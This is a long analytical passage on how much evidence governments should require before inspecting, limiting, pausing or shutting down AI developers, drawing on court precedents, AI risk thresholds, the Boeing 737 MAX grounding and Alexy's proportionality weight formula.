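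The trial lasted 139 days, with more than 100 witnesses. Studies had shown that asbestos caused cancer in workers who breathed a lot of it. At Silver Bay, nobody could say how much fibre was in the air, only that there was more than in St. Paul. Nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres did any harm. The trial court ordered a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents. Before the results came in, the plaintiffs' main medical witness said that if the samples contained no appreciable asbestos, he would risk the opinion that there was no danger so far. The study found virtually none, and the plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to settle the question.

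In April 1974 the trial judge, Miles Lord, ordered Reserve Mining to stop its discharges immediately, which meant closing the plant. Appeal judges suspended the order two days later. In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the full Eighth Circuit accepted that harm was not "more likely than not", so the government would have lost on the balance of probabilities. But Arnold Brown, the trial court's medical expert, had testified that although he could not predict any cancers, as a doctor he did not want a known carcinogen in people's air and water. The judges held that this "reasonable medical concern" justified an order to stop the pollution. They took their reasoning from Wright's first dissent in *Ethyl*, and a year later Wright cited them in his majority opinion, so the two leading precedents rest partly on each other.

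The concern did not justify closing the plant immediately. Reserve had more than 3,000 employees and had invested over $350 million. The judges called the closure an abuse of discretion because its economic damage was clearly predictable and the health effects were not. They found some merit in the union's argument that unemployment might harm workers' families more surely than the lake water would.

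The Eighth Circuit set deadlines according to the strength of the evidence. The evidence against the air emissions was stronger, so the company had to start reducing them immediately, towards the fibre levels of a city such as St. Paul. To end its discharges into the water, it had a reasonable time to move its waste to a site on land, which it expected to cost $243 million. If Minnesota finally refused it an acceptable site, it had a year to wind down the plant. Either side could ask for new deadlines if later research suggested the danger was greater or smaller.

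So the judges decided whether to act based on the size of the possible harm, and how harshly to act based on the weakness of the evidence and the cost of closure. The formula gives the same pattern, because a gradual clean-up has a much lower C than a sudden closure and therefore a much lower p*.

The dumping continued for five years after the appeal ruling. The appeals court removed Lord from the case in January 1976 for bias and for deliberately disregarding its ruling, according to ELR's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The company and the state still could not agree on a site, and the U.S. District Court for Minnesota's *Order Terminating Discharge of Taconite Tailings*, by Lord's successor, Edward Devitt, set an end to the dumping. The Star Tribune's *Forty years ago this week* (2020), a commentary by four veterans of the dispute, gives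 March 16, 1980 as the last day of dumping, 11 years after the first enforcement action. At 67,000 tons a day, Reserve would have put another 120 million tons into the lake in those five years.

The judges could accept a delay because they did not think the danger was imminent, and asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop. A training run may last only months. If a government gave an AI developer a "reasonable time" to comply, the developer could finish the run and start selling the model before that time ran out.

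### The Benzene decision

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court limited how far regulators could lower the proof required when the stakes are high. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million in workplace air to one. It had little evidence of harm at ten parts or below, and relied on a policy of assuming that no level of a carcinogen is safe and setting the limit as low as industry could manage. The Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at ten parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk of serious illness.

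Stevens applied the balance of probabilities to whether the risk was significant, so OSHA did not have to prove that any worker would probably fall ill. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. A regulator could therefore act on a very small probability of harm if it could show, by ordinary proof, that the probability was that high. It could also make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain. Stevens's test is an evidence floor, a minimum strength of evidence required however high the stakes are.

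Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the test put the burden of scientific uncertainty on workers. OSHA did the risk assessment and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987, so in this case the test delayed the limit by seven years but did not change it.

Stevens's test would be harder to meet for AI. If each of 30,000 workers faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, about 30 will die, and epidemiologists can look for those deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a single worldwide disaster usually produces no deaths to study. A legislature that wanted a minimum standard of evidence for such an event would have to specify what kind of evidence could meet it.

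### A tip about a gun and a tip about a bomb

Courts have also considered whether higher stakes justify weaker evidence in policing. An anonymous caller told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched a 15-year-old, J.L., and found one. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful because the police had no reason to think the caller was reliable. It also refused to make an exception for guns. But Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that the Court was not requiring a report of a bomb to be as reliable as a report of a gun.

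The remark was not part of the ruling, and lower courts have disagreed about how far it goes, mostly in cases about drunk drivers. Vermont's highest court upheld a stop based on an anonymous tip in 2000, comparing a drunk driver to a mobile bomb. Virginia's highest court rejected a similar stop in 2008. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a stop made after a 911 caller reported that a truck had just run her off the road. The majority relied mainly on signs that the caller was telling the truth, such as how quickly she had called and the chance that the police could trace her. Judges seem more willing to call evidence reliable than to admit that they are accepting weaker evidence because of the danger.

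One reason Ginsburg refused the gun exception was that it would let anyone have an enemy searched by making a false call. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise, because under rule S an accuser who alleges a greater danger needs less proof. A company that wanted a government to pause its rival's training run would have a strong incentive to describe the danger as enormous.

### Risk thresholds for AI

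The idea appears in AI governance as the risk threshold, the highest level of risk that a company or government will accept. Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but accept less serious "major" failures up to about once in 100,000 hours. As under rule S, the permitted probability falls as the harm grows.

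In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung asked whether AI companies should do the same. At the time, companies used capability thresholds to define which models they considered too dangerous to release. These thresholds concern what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers can check this, at least roughly, but the tests don't measure how many people would try to make such a weapon or how many would die if one of them succeeded.

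A simplified example shows how the two kinds of threshold are connected. Suppose a company accepts at most ten extra expected deaths a year from biological attacks, that 20 people a year attempt one, and that each successful attack kills 1,000. Its model may then raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than 10 ÷ (20 × 1,000), or 0.05 percentage points. If a successful attack would kill 100,000, the limit falls to 0.0005 percentage points, and no practical test could detect such a small change.

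Koessler and her colleagues write that a company can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing a model's estimated risk with it, or indirectly, to help decide where to set capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so for now they recommend the indirect use. They also think that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set risk thresholds. This is a cautious version of rule S, in which the stakes influence where capability thresholds go but day-to-day decisions depend on evidence about what a model can do.

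Companies have mostly kept their capability thresholds since then, without showing how they derived them from an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closer than most by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm. This fits the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave companies for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

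Regulators have also been cautious about relying on risk estimates. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define tiers of systemic risk by what their models can do. It lets them add estimates of the risk itself but doesn't require it. No major government appears to have published a maximum acceptable probability for an AI catastrophe.

### What a fixed standard ignores

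The best argument for rule S is that a fixed standard of proof stays the same however much a mistake would cost. Suppose a government may order the $20 billion pause only if p is at least 50%, and it faces two dangers, each with a 10% chance of being real. One would do $10 billion of damage and the other $1 trillion. The standard blocks the pause in both cases. That is right for the smaller danger, where the pause would prevent only $0.6 billion of damage on average. For the larger one, it would prevent $60 billion on average, so blocking it causes an average net loss of $40 billion.

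If the chance of each danger is instead 60%, the standard allows the pause in both cases, although against the smaller danger it would prevent only $3.6 billion in expected harm, less than a fifth of its cost. So the fixed standard gives the wrong answer for the larger danger when the evidence is weak and for the smaller one when it is strong. No other percentage would fix this, because the right percentage for the smaller danger is a hundred times that for the larger.

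A legislature that sets a 50% standard for this pause is in effect assuming the harm would be about $67 billion. If it thinks the harm could plausibly be $1 trillion, it has either made a mistake or decided to value something other than expected loss, such as protection against abuse of the power. Valuing something else is a respectable reason for a high standard, but legislators should have to defend it openly.

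### Guesses about harm and effectiveness

The weakness of rule S is that it needs values for L and e, and nobody has good ones for the largest AI dangers. Hand saw a similar problem in his own formula. In 1949 he wrote that the cost of taking care was the only one of his three factors that anyone could ever put a number on, and that often even this was impossible. A developer can estimate what a pause would cost, and has an incentive to exaggerate it, but the harm that the pause would prevent is mostly a matter of judgement.

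The value of e depends heavily on what other companies do. If rivals at home and abroad keep training, pausing one laboratory might prevent 5% of the harm instead of 60%. For a harm of $1 trillion, p* would rise from 3.3% to 40%. If the pause gave the lead to a less careful company, e would be negative, and a larger L would strengthen the case against the pause. People who cite enormous stakes to justify a measure often say much less about whether it would work.

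L is an average over many possible outcomes, and rare ones can account for much of it. Suppose that if a danger is real, there is a 90% chance that it does $10 billion of damage, a 9.9% chance that it does $1 trillion and a 0.1% chance that it does $100 trillion. The average is $208 billion, and almost half of it comes from the last outcome. Dropping that outcome raises p* from 16% to 31%. Whether officials may order the pause could therefore depend on a one-in-a-thousand possibility that no experiment can confirm or rule out.

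Officials often make this worse by writing "catastrophic" instead of a figure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the term "catastrophic risk" for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Other people use the same word for the collapse of civilisation. The example pause could never be worth its cost if the harm were $1 billion, but at $1 trillion it needs a probability of only 3.3%. The Eighth Circuit made the same complaint about Lord's finding that Reserve's waste "substantially" endangered people's health, because the word measured neither the probability nor the severity of the harm.

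## The two rules applied to the same numbers

Rule S becomes an evidence threshold once L is fixed. The rule allows rung k if p × L ≥ h(k), or equivalently if p ≥ h(k) ÷ L. With L fixed, h(k) ÷ L is a fixed probability, like t(k) in rule E. For example, a statute might allow a pause when the expected harm reaches $60 billion and require officials to put the harm from a runaway research loop at $1 trillion. Officials would then only have to decide whether p is at least 6%, so a statute with a 6% evidence threshold would always produce the same decision.

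The two rules give different results only when someone may revise L from case to case. An official who raises L from $1 trillion to $10 trillion cuts the probability needed for the pause from 6% to 0.6%, with no new evidence that the danger is real. The freedom to revise L is useful if the danger really is ten times worse than the one the legislature had in mind, but it is also the easiest way to get around the rule.

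### Choosing among rungs

The formula for a single measure compares it with doing nothing, but a government with a ladder also has to compare it with the next milder measure. Each rung has a total expected cost:

C(k) + p × L × (1 − e(k)).

The first term is the intervention cost, and the second is the average harm that the measure fails to prevent. The total for doing nothing is p × L, because C and e are both zero on rung 0. The best rung is the one with the lowest total.

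Moving up from rung k to rung k + 1 adds C(k+1) − C(k) to the cost and prevents an extra share e(k+1) − e(k) of the harm. The move pays when

p > (C(k+1) − C(k)) ÷ (L × (e(k+1) − e(k))),

that is, when p exceeds the added cost divided by L times the added effectiveness. Call this the step-up probability.

The values below are invented for illustration, and nobody should read them as estimates for any real company.

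| Rung | Cost (C) | Effectiveness (e) | Added cost | Added effectiveness | Added cost ÷ added effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspection | $0.1bn | 0.05 | $0.1bn | 0.05 | $2bn |
| 2. Safeguards or release limits | $2bn | 0.3 | $1.9bn | 0.25 | $7.6bn |
| 3. Pause of named runs | $20bn | 0.6 | $18bn | 0.3 | $60bn |
| 4. Shutdown | $150bn | 0.8 | $130bn | 0.2 | $650bn |

The last column gives the expected harm, p × L, at which each rung becomes better than the one below it. A legislature that accepted these costs and effects could use those four figures as h(1) to h(4) in rule S, and the harshest rung the rule allowed would then also be the best one.

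That only works if the last column rises from rung to rung. If release limits prevented 8% of the harm instead of 30%, moving from inspection (rung 1) to release limits (rung 2) would need $63 billion of expected harm, but moving straight from inspection to a pause would need only $36 billion. Release limits would then never be the best choice.

Dividing the last column by L gives the step-up probabilities. The rule E column uses McCauliff's averages for reasonable suspicion, probable cause, and clear and convincing evidence. Rung 3 uses 51% for "more likely than not".

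| Step up to | Rule E, any L | Rule S, L = $100bn | Rule S, L = $1tn | Rule S, L = $100tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 1 | 30% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Rung 2 | 45% | 7.6% | 0.76% | 0.0076% |
| Rung 3 | 51% | 60% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Rung 4 | 75% | Never | 65% | 0.65% |

An inspection costs so little that a 2% chance of a $100 billion harm justifies it, as does a 1 in 50,000 chance of a $100 trillion harm. Justifying release limits takes a little under four times the probability that justifies an inspection, whatever the size of the harm, L. A pause costs $18 billion more than release limits and prevents another 30% of the harm. If L is $100 billion, that 30% is $30 billion, so the harm has to be 60% likely to justify the extra cost. The required probability falls to 6% if L is $1 trillion and to 0.06% if L is $100 trillion.

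The shutdown row has the widest range. Closing the company costs $130 billion more than pausing its training runs and prevents another 20% of the harm. If L is $100 billion, that 20% is worth at most $20 billion, so no probability justifies closing and the cell reads "never". If L is $1 trillion, it is worth $200 billion, and closing is justified at a probability of 65%. If L is $100 trillion, it is worth $20 trillion, and a probability of about one in 150 is enough.

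No single value of L would produce the whole rule E column. A 30% threshold for inspections is right if the harm is about $7 billion, 45% for release limits if it is $17 billion, 51% for a pause if it is $118 billion, and 75% for a shutdown if it is $867 billion. The courtroom standards are too close together. They rise by a factor of 2.5 from lowest to highest, while the step-up probabilities for any fixed L rise by a factor of 325, because a shutdown costs 1,500 times as much as an inspection. A legislature that copied its standards of proof from the courts would make inspections far too hard to order compared with shutdowns. The legislature could reply that it expects officials to use the harsher powers only against larger dangers, but rule E doesn't require this.

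### The same 5% with three sizes of harm

Now suppose the evidence puts the chance of danger at 5%. Rule E permits no measure, since even an inspection requires a chance of at least 30%. The next table shows the total expected cost of each rung, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Rung | L = $100bn | L = $1tn | L = $100tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Nothing | $5bn | $50bn | $5,000bn |
| 1. Inspection | **$4.85bn** | $47.6bn | $4,750bn |
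| 2. Safeguards or release limits | $5.5bn | **$37bn** | $3,502bn |
| 3. Pause of named runs | $22bn | $40bn | $2,020bn |
| 4. Shutdown | $151bn | $160bn | **$1,150bn** |

If the possible harm is $100 billion, inspection is the best option, but it is only $150 million better than doing nothing. Release limits would prevent more harm than inspection but have a lower net benefit, and the two harsher restrictions would cost several times the entire expected harm.

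With a $1 trillion harm, the best choice is rung 2, release limits. A pause costs $18 billion more and prevents only another $15 billion of expected harm. But the pause is $10 billion better than doing nothing, so an official who had only the single-measure formula would have ordered it. Using that formula leads to a much larger mistake with a shutdown. Closing the company is better than doing nothing once the probability of harm reaches about 19%, but at that probability the shutdown has a total cost of $188 billion, compared with $96 billion for the pause. The pause remains the better choice until the probability reaches 65%.

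With a $100 trillion harm, each rung beats the one below it by a wide margin, and rule S selects the shutdown.

So with the same evidence and the same ladder, three officials who disagree only about L would choose differently, one ordering an inspection, another release limits and the third a shutdown. At p = 5%, inspection is best for harms between $40 billion and $152 billion, release limits up to $1.2 trillion, a pause up to $13 trillion, and a shutdown beyond that. Raising L by a factor of about 85 can therefore move the choice from an inspection to a shutdown, and people who discuss AI catastrophes can easily differ by more than that. Rule S is only as reliable as the estimate of L. The choice also depends on the cost of a shutdown. If closing the company cost $1.5 trillion instead of $150 billion, because hospitals, banks and other firms depended on its models, the pause would be the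 best choice at 5% even with $100 trillion at stake.

Rule E errs in the other direction when the evidence is strong. At p = 80%, it allows a shutdown whatever the size of the harm. If L is $100 billion, the total expected cost is $166 billion for a shutdown, $80 billion for doing nothing and $52 billion for a pause. Rule E lets officials choose the pause, but it also lets them choose the shutdown, which costs more than twice as much as doing nothing.

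The formula multiplies L by the added effectiveness, so halving either one doubles the step-up probability. If rivals kept training and the pause prevented 35% of the harm instead of 60%, it would add only five percentage points to what release limits achieve. With L at $1 trillion, the step-up probability would then rise from 6% to 36%. It would also rise, to 18%, if the pause still prevented 60% of the harm but release limits improved to prevent 50%. So a government that gets better at rung 2 needs rung 3 less often, however large the possible harm.

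The formula undervalues inspections because it counts only the harm they prevent directly. Suppose an inspection could settle whether the danger was real before the government had to choose any other measure. With L at $1 trillion and p at 5%, the government would do nothing in the 95% of cases without danger and order a shutdown in the other 5%, for an average cost of about $17.5 billion. Without the inspection's answer, the lowest average cost it can achieve is $37 billion. The information would therefore be worth nearly $20 billion, about 200 times what the inspection costs. This is an upper limit, because real inspections give partial and sometimes late answers. It also assumes that nothing goes wrong while the government waits. Aviation regulators disagreed about that risk in March 2019.

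### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion quickly fell on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. A faulty sensor had reported that the nose was too high, so MCAS kept pushing it down. Eight days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if this happened. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

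In December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its estimated 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. This was the kind of expected-harm calculation that rule S requires. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, a result above 0.02 obliges the FAA to issue at least a directive, and the MAX's result was 15.4. But the directive already existed, and Boeing expected to have the fix within months.

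The FAA's estimate also relied on a guess that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds expected under FAA guidance, and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method takes a qualitative judgement and "makes it look quantitative".

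On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Over the next three days, regulators reached opposite conclusions from much the same facts.

| Date | Regulator | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | China | Grounds the aircraft | Both were new and crashed during take-off; "zero tolerance for safety hazards" |
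| March 11 | United States | Lets it fly | No data on which to act |
| March 12 | Britain | Grounds it | Similarity of the two accidents |
| March 12 | Ireland | Grounds it | Not enough information from the flight data recorder |
| March 12 | European Union | Grounds it | A similar cause "cannot be excluded" |
| March 12, evening | United States | Lets it fly | "No basis to order grounding" |
| March 13 | United States | Grounds it | New evidence from the wreckage and satellite data |

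China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 Max 8, within 20 hours of the crash, according to Zhou and Lu's *China's 'zero tolerance' attitude means grounding troubled Boeing 737 Max 8*. Its order affected 96 aircraft, more than a quarter of the world fleet, according to AIN's *China, Ethiopian Airlines Ground Their Max 8 Fleets* (2019). CGTN's *China to suspend commercial flights of Boeing 737 Max 8 jets* (2019) reports that flights could resume after China's regulator was convinced that the model was safe. This condition put the burden of proof on Boeing.

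The same day, the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) acknowledged that outside reports were drawing similarities between the crashes, but said the agency had not "been provided data to draw any conclusions or take any actions". Ireland's regulator, the IAA (2019), had no better information but stopped flights as a precaution because it lacked data from the recorder. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reasoned similarly, writing in its directive that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events" (quoted in Sam Chui's *EASA orders suspension of 737 MAX 8 and MAX 9 operations*, 2019). Anthropic and OpenAI later used the same trigger for their own models, whereas here a government used it to restrict others.

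The FAA repeated its position at 6:10 p.m. on March 12, adding that no other regulator had given it data that would justify action. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials the flight paths of the two aircraft overlaid. Investigators had also found a part from the Ethiopian aircraft's wing flaps in the retracted position, and MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX at 3 p.m.

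The standard of proof behind that order was quite low, closer to reasonable suspicion than to the balance of probabilities. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) refers to "some similarities" that called for further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA needed no more certainty than Ireland or the EU did, but it wanted the suspicion to rest on physical and flight data rather than on the circumstances of the crashes. The order was also limited. Aircraft in the air could finish their flights, operators could get permits to move empty ones, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a court of appeals to review the order.

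### What came out later

A 2023 review by the US Transportation Department's inspector general showed that the FAA's staff had been divided over grounding the aircraft. Individual engineers in its Seattle office had recommended it because the accidents looked alike. One of them drafted a risk estimate on March 12. David Shepardson of Reuters reports that the estimate was more than 13 times the FAA's guideline, and that an official took it to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer never finished the draft, and managers never reviewed it, because the detailed flight data had not arrived.

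However, the evidence was mixed. The FAA received preliminary flight data on March 11 but struggled to compare it with the more detailed Lion Air data, and early reports about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not be involved. The inspector general found that emails from those days supported the FAA's account of why it had waited, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. HSToday reports that the FAA's steps were consistent with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident.

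The 25% figure works out to about a 0.5% chance of another crash per day across the whole fleet. The FAA acted roughly two and a half days after China, and US airlines flew 74 of the 387 aircraft. If the danger was the same for every aircraft, the delay exposed American passengers to about a 0.2% chance of another crash. The risk was small, but the FAA did not know how small because it had no finished estimate at the time.

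The decision in December looks worse. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly over the fleet and its 30 years, the chance of a crash in any 60 days is about 0.7% for the number of aircraft flying in March 2019. The estimate in the March draft was nearly 40 times higher, and the main event in between was the second crash. An estimate that can move that far after one event rests on very little evidence, which is a reason to be careful about using it to justify months of flying.

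It is unclear whether grounding the aircraft would have passed a strict cost-benefit test. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people each, so a 25% chance of another one means about 43 expected deaths in 60 days. At $10 million per death, roughly the value that US transport regulators use, those deaths amount to about $430 million. According to Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, the grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, or some $2 billion every 60 days. Much of that cost came from the defect rather than the grounding order, and a third crash would have cost airlines and Boeing far more than the value of the lives lost. Still, a version of rule S that counted only deaths could have kept the aircraft flying, so the losses officials include in L matter even when they can count the victims.

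The grounding also cost much more than anyone expected at the time. On March 11 the FAA still planned to require the new software by April, and it called the grounding temporary. During the long delay, Boeing found rags, tools and other debris, some of it in fuel tanks, inside about half of the some 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. The delay also exposed wiring that did not meet safety rules and a second software fault that could have moved the tail surface out of the pilots' control. Harsh measures usually produce less evidence than inspections, but this one gave engineers a reason and the time to look for other problems.

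The regulators who acted first on the 737 MAX were right, but people remember the case, like tobacco and climate change, because the danger was real. The FAA had acted on less harm in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after battery fires that killed nobody. That was the last new type it had grounded before the MAX (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019).

The case is also a poor test of rule S against rule E. Every regulator was judging the same aircraft, and none argued that another crash would be worse than the others thought. With L the same for everyone, the two rules are equivalent, so the regulators can only have disagreed about how likely the danger was, what counted as evidence of it, and who had to prove what. Ireland and the United States cited the same lack of data for opposite decisions, which suggests that the burden of proof mattered most.

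Aviation regulators could also reason from past crashes, and airlines could put passengers on other aircraft. A government worried about a self-sustaining research loop would have no past accidents to compare. Its officials would disagree about L by factors of a hundred or more, and the 737 MAX case is no evidence of how well anyone makes decisions in that situation.

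## What proportionality doctrine asks of a restriction

In most democracies, whether a legislature chose rule E or rule S, a company could still ask judges to decide whether a particular order went too far. Judges most often apply a test called proportionality. It began in Prussian police law, and courts in Germany, Britain, Canada and the European Union now use versions of it. An AI developer could base its challenge on its property rights or its freedom to do business, which European law protects for companies as well as for people.

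### Four steps, applied to a pause

Suppose a government orders Anthropic to pause two named training runs for six months because it fears a runaway research loop. Judges would review the order in four steps. Some lawyers combine the first two steps and count three, but Martin Borowski notes in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that this makes no substantive difference.

The order needs a legitimate aim, and public safety clearly qualifies. The government would lose on this point only if ministers had some other purpose, such as helping a rival company or punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

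The pause must also be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. A small contribution is enough, so in the ladder's terms, e only has to be above zero. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose account of proportionality is the most influential, explains this requirement in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (2003). If a measure burdens one interest and helps no other, a government can drop it without anyone losing. A pause would fail this step if its only effect were to let a less careful rival take the lead.

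Necessity is a harder test, which rules out the pause if a milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. With the invented values used earlier, release limits prevent 30% of the harm and a pause prevents 60%, so the pause passes. It would also pass if release limits prevented 59%, although it costs $18 billion more. British judges, following Lord Reed in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), instead ask whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without "unacceptably compromising" its objective. A British court could therefore reject the pause in the 59% case. Some AI bills would write a version of the necessity test into statute.

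Alexy adds that the milder measure may hurt someone else, in which case the necessity test cannot settle which measure to choose. For example, release limits keep a model from customers who already want it, while pausing unfinished training runs does not affect those customers until later.

A restriction that passes the earlier steps goes to the last one, balancing, where judges ask whether its burden is out of proportion to the good it does. This is the first step where the probability and size of the harm matter. Critics have also attacked this step the most, because "out of proportion" gives judges very little guidance.

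### Alexy's two laws

Alexy tried to structure the last step with his first law of balancing, which holds that the more a measure sets back one right or interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. German judges applied this reasoning to health warnings on cigarette packets. They called the result obvious because the warnings were a light burden on manufacturers and the danger of smoking was grave. A ban on all tobacco products would have been a serious interference. On the AI ladder, a reporting duty is close to the warning label and a shutdown is close to the ban. A pause of named runs falls between them, and is probably a serious interference for a company that depends on its next model.

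Under the second law of balancing, set out in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003), the more heavily an interference with a constitutional right weighs, the more certain its premises must be. This is the version of rule E found in constitutional theory.

Alexy combined the two laws in what he called the weight formula. Leaving out a term for the general importance of each right, which cancels when the two sides are equal, it is

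W = (I₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × R₂).

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the company's right, and I₂ is how serious the harm would be if the government did nothing. Each can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). R₁ and R₂ are how reliable the premises on each side are. They can be reliable (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). The measure fails if W is above 1 and stands if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, there is a tie, which Alexy leaves to the legislature. Borowski points out that giving the government the benefit of a tie is a substantive choice that the structure of the test does not require.

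If the pause is a serious interference and its burden is certain, the numerator is 4 × 1. A runaway research loop would be a serious harm, but on the published evidence it is at best plausible, so the denominator is 4 × ½. W is therefore 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the pause fails. The next table gives W for every combination when the harm is serious.

| Interference | Reliable evidence of harm | Plausible | Not evidently false |
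|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 0.25, stands | 0.5, stands | 1, tie |
| Moderate (2) | 0.5, stands | 1, tie | 2, fails |
| Serious (4) | 1, tie | 2, fails | 4, fails |

If ties go to the government, the result is an evidence ladder in which a light measure needs only evidence that is not evidently false, a moderate one needs plausible evidence, and a serious one needs reliable evidence. Because the harm is already at its highest grade, nobody can lower these requirements by describing a worse disaster, as an official could under rule S.

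Below that ceiling, Alexy's formula works much like rule S. When a measure's burden is certain, the reliability it needs is I₁ ÷ I₂, which has the same form as p* = C ÷ (e × L). Against a moderate harm, for instance, a moderate measure needs reliable evidence and a serious one can never pass. So the formula is closer to a stakes-based rule with a cap on L than Alexy's second law suggests.

R₂ differs from p, however, because it covers how well the evidence supports everything the government assumes, including that the measure will work. It therefore includes some factors that neither rule E nor rule S counts, such as whether an estimate rests on a hundred tests or on none.

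Alexy's worked example is a German ruling on cannabis. The judges accepted the criminal ban although the legislature's belief that it was necessary was only "maintainable", the middle grade on his scale. Alexy inferred that the interference with liberty could be moderate at most, since a serious one would have produced a result of 2 in his formula and the ban would have failed. He was working backwards from the outcome to a grade the judges had not stated. This helps show what a court must have assumed, but it is weak evidence that the judges could have used the formula to decide the case.

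### Finer grades

Three grades are crude, so Alexy also offers a scale of nine, which divides light, moderate and serious into three grades each. The values double at every step, from 1 to 256. He prefers doubling to counting from 1 to 9 because he thinks the power of a right grows faster than the interference with it. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub gets a weight of 256 on the doubling scale, compared with 8 if one subtracts grades that run from 1 to 9.

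The finer scale can reverse the result for the pause. Suppose the pause scores 64, the bottom of the serious range, and a loop that might end civilisation scores 256, the top. If reliability keeps its three values, the loop's score is still 256 × ¼ = 64 even when the evidence is merely not evidently false. That is a tie, so the pause stands, whereas on the three-step scale the result was 4 and the pause clearly failed. Finer grades let high stakes make up for weak evidence, as in rule S.

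They do so only up to a point. A shutdown graded 256 would still need reliable evidence, because no harm ranks higher. Alexy also says one could refine the reliability scale. If it had nine values too, halving at each step, ¼ would be the third-best grade of evidence instead of the worst, and the same pause would again need strong support. The formula doesn't specify how many grades there should be, so a government could win or lose the same case depending on who drew up the scales.

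The ceiling also means that a disaster that killed a hundred thousand people and one that killed everybody could both get the top grade. This makes sense as protection against officials who exaggerate, but it discards information that a careful official would want to use.

The Lisbon legal theorist David Duarte thinks the formula misrepresents the two laws behind it. In *Una vez más* (2026) he argues that the laws are separate limits and that a measure must pass both. Its benefit and the certainty of its premises must each at least equal its burden. On a common scale from 1 to 256, a pause with a burden of 64 against a harm of 256 easily passes the test of benefit. If the certainty is only 16, the pause fails the test of certainty, and raising the harm can't help. Duarte's version is rule E with an added check on the stakes.

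He also finds that, because the formula discounts uncertain burdens, ignorance about a measure's burdens makes it easier to justify. Suppose a pause would be a serious interference, but the premises behind that judgement are merely not evidently false, while the harm is moderate and certain. The formula divides 4 × ¼ by 2 × 1, which gives ½, so the pause is justified even though the interference is more serious than the harm. This would give an AI regulator a perverse reason not to find out how a pause affects a company. Duarte avoids the problem by requiring certainty about the premises on both sides. Borowski finds the discount plausible when judges weigh a right against a public good, but says reliability may work better as an all-or-nothing threshold in other fields, such as criminal law.

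### Weighing things that have no common measure

A more basic objection is that nobody can weigh a company's idle computers against a risk to people's lives, because the two have no common unit. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that, without rational standards, judges weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". The constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink thinks judges should stop after the suitability and necessity tests, which depend on predictions instead of values. Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* lists several other critics who object that there is no scale for comparing rights.

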